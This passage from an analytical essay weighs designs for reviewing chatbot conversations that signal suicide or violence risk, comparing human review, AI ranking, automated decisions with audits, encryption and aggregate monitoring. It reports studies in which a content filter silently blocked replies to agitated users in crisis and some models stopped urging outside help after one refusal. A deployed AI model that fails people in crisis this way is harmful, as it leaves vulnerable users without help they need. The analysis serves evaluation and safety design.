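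OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but did not say how long. Short retention protects people who were briefly upset, but it loses evidence of dangers that develop slowly. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened about eight months after the suspect's violent conversations. OpenAI describes the notes as an aid for ChatGPT and does not mention human reviewers using them. If reviewers did use them, they would need links to the original messages to check for mistakes and omissions.

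### AI decisions with human audits

If AI makes the decisions, they would take seconds at any hour, and people could spend their time reviewing a sample. As calculated earlier, eleven people could read the chats of 100,000 unflagged users a year, which would give a fairly good estimate of how many cases the software misses. But this audit mainly helps future users.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the AI is allowed to do. At 71 percent precision, calling the police automatically would send them after 600,000 harmless people a week. Showing the same people a helpline number would do much less damage. A company can weigh misses against false alarms as Cerebral did, but set a different threshold for each action. If it judges that failing to show a helpline number to someone in danger is 99 times as bad as showing one needlessly, it should show the number whenever the chance of danger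 is above 1 percent. If it judges that an unnecessary police visit is as bad as failing to report a real threat, it should call the police only when the chance of a real threat is above 50 percent. The software can apply these weights, but people should set them because they are moral judgments.

Audits can also find failures that don't show up in ordinary statistics. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations because of a content filter. The filter blocked 34.2 percent of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8 percent of those about suicide planning. A company that counted only harmful replies would have recorded the missing replies as successes, and would have had to check which conversations went unanswered to find the problem.

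### When the chatbot is the only responder

The chatbot is already in the conversation, so it can respond without waiting for a reviewer or exposing the chat to anyone. It also reaches people whom no review team would have the capacity to contact. Research described in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

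DistressBench, published the same month and probably the research in question, tested 25 models. Among replies that met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, 35.3 percent missed at least one recommended resource, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies. In 94.5 percent, the chatbot had offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5 percent offered none, so chatbots that recognized a crisis failed to offer any route to human help about 2 percent of the time.

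Tests with simulated teenagers a year earlier had worse results. General chatbots failed to refer them to appropriate resources in about 25 percent of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. The tests differ too much to show how far chatbots have improved since.

A referral helps only if the user follows it, and many refuse. After the first reply, Nepal and colleagues had the simulated user decline with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five model lines with an older and a newer version, the newer one stopped sooner.

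The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did so once the user changed the subject. Giving up sooner is not necessarily worse, since a chatbot that repeats a phone number ten times may drive the user away. But only 2 percent of replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, which seems an obvious question for a helper to ask. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so users may see different behavior.

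Chatbots also tend not to follow up. Min and colleagues created simulated users based on the real histories of 22 people, ran 60 chat sessions for each, and inserted a crisis halfway through. The assistant remembered earlier chats and rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often didn't follow up or plan next steps. It also recommended things before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. The assistant was a fairly small model, so larger ones might do better.

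Letting users choose a contact adds a person who can follow up, but only for users who have named one. NPR had trouble finding ChatGPT's version of this feature, and setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Suppose 1 percent of users have named a contact and are flagged as often as everyone else. After both AI stages, reviewers would have 20,600 possible notices to check each week, enough work for 114 people. A team that small could keep up mainly because 99 percent of users had not named a contact.

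### What encryption would leave visible

All human review depends on the company being able to read conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI said that its long-term plans included *client-side encryption* for ChatGPT. The user's device would encrypt messages with a key that OpenAI does not have, so a reviewer who opened the stored chat would see only meaningless characters. ChatGPT needs readable text to write an answer, so the text would have to be briefly readable to software that employees can't inspect.

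OpenAI said fully automated systems would look for danger, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to a small, highly vetted team. It did not explain how the team would read a conversation that even OpenAI can't access. The software could release a flagged chat to reviewers, but then privacy would depend on the detector's precision. It could also ask the user for permission, which someone planning an attack would refuse, or send reviewers an alert without the conversation.

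OpenAI is testing the last of these with business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for dangerous patterns across a customer's conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and choose what to share. Anthropic instead requires business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

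Alerts that leave out the conversation's content would be a poor basis for helping a suicidal person. A bank's security team can investigate an alert by opening the bank's own records, but someone alone at home has no one to do that. At 71 percent precision, about three in ten alerts would be false alarms, and a reviewer who saw only "self-harm, severe" could not tell which ones, so the review would only add delay.

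Encryption would also prevent audits of random conversations. A company could test its detector on invented chats or on ones that users volunteered, but neither would show what the detector misses in the chats people most want to keep private. However, encryption might let ChatGPT's advice reach people who would hold back if they expected a human reader.

ChatGPT's existing privacy features do not go this far. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN but aren't end-to-end encrypted and don't change how long the company keeps it (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). OpenAI may also keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

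A company could instead show its staff only aggregate patterns, as Anthropic's Clio does. Analysts might notice that more users are discussing a new method of self-harm and change how the chatbot responds. That could help thousands of later users, but no one would contact the users whose chats revealed the pattern.

### The six designs compared

The table uses the example detector's flags for suicidal planning. It assumes two minutes per case for summaries. The privacy column counts harmless users whose chats or summaries a person reads each week.

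| Design | Reviewers | Time to a decision | Harmless users read | Who gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | 75,600 | Under an hour if fully staffed | 12 million | Users the detector misses |
| AI ranks, people read the top | 11,400 for the top 15% of flags; 114 for the top 0.15% | Quick at the top, never for the rest | 600,000; about 6,000 or fewer | Indirect or calm messages that rank low |
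| AI summarizes, people decide | 15,100 | Under an hour if fully staffed | 12 million, mostly as summaries | Users whose decisive line the summary omits |
| AI decides, people audit | 11 | Seconds | About 1,900 | Anyone the AI misjudges, until an audit leads to a fix |
| Chatbot offers a helpline or contact | None for helplines; 114 if 1% of users name a contact | Seconds for a helpline; longer for a contact | None; about 6,000 | Users who refuse help or never opted in |
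| People see only patterns | A few analysts | Days or weeks | None | Every individual who needs a person to step in |

All six designs also depend on software to notice the danger, so any of them could miss people who write in a poorly tested language or hide a plan inside a story. Companies can combine designs, for example by having the chatbot respond to everyone while human reviewers read a small ranked queue. The combination catches more people only if its parts miss different cases.

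### Where a person adds most

The case for moving human effort from individual chats to testing and auditing is strong. In the chain with two AI stages, a reviewer reads 180 cases a week and finds about 108 people in danger. If testers improved ChatGPT enough that 1 percent more of the 1.8 million got a suitable response, 18,000 more people a week would benefit, about the number that 166 reviewers find. This comparison overstates the value of testing, because a better reply usually helps less than a call that brings a parent home. But testers don't have to repeat the work every week.

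DistressBench suggests that most companies could make such improvements with existing technology. The best model it tested met 74.6 percent of the criteria for calming a crisis, compared with 46 percent for the median model. People and AI can also divide the work of testing. Clinicians wrote and corrected the tests and labeled the replies to 75 of them. AI judges could then score almost 54,000 conversations, and they agreed slightly more with individual clinicians than the clinicians agreed with one another. Nepal and colleagues found a drop in persistence in newer models, which is a reason to repeat such tests with every release.

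A person has to decide what to do about a user who may be planning to kill someone, and answer for that decision, because testing can't settle it. OpenAI's software found the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, but employees disagreed about what to do. A person can also notice when a case doesn't fit the rules, and is less likely than a second language model to miss the same things as the detector.

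That last advantage disappears if reviewers just accept the AI's conclusion, as people with automation bias often do. Reviewers should therefore read the conversation and record a judgment before they see the risk score. This takes longer, but few cases need it. OpenAI makes about 15 police referrals a week, and if three people each spent two hours on every one, the work would keep three full-time reviewers busy. Ten times as many cases would need only thirty. Most of the staffing problem is finding those cases among millions of flags, and companies can give much of that search to AI while people still decide whether to call the police.
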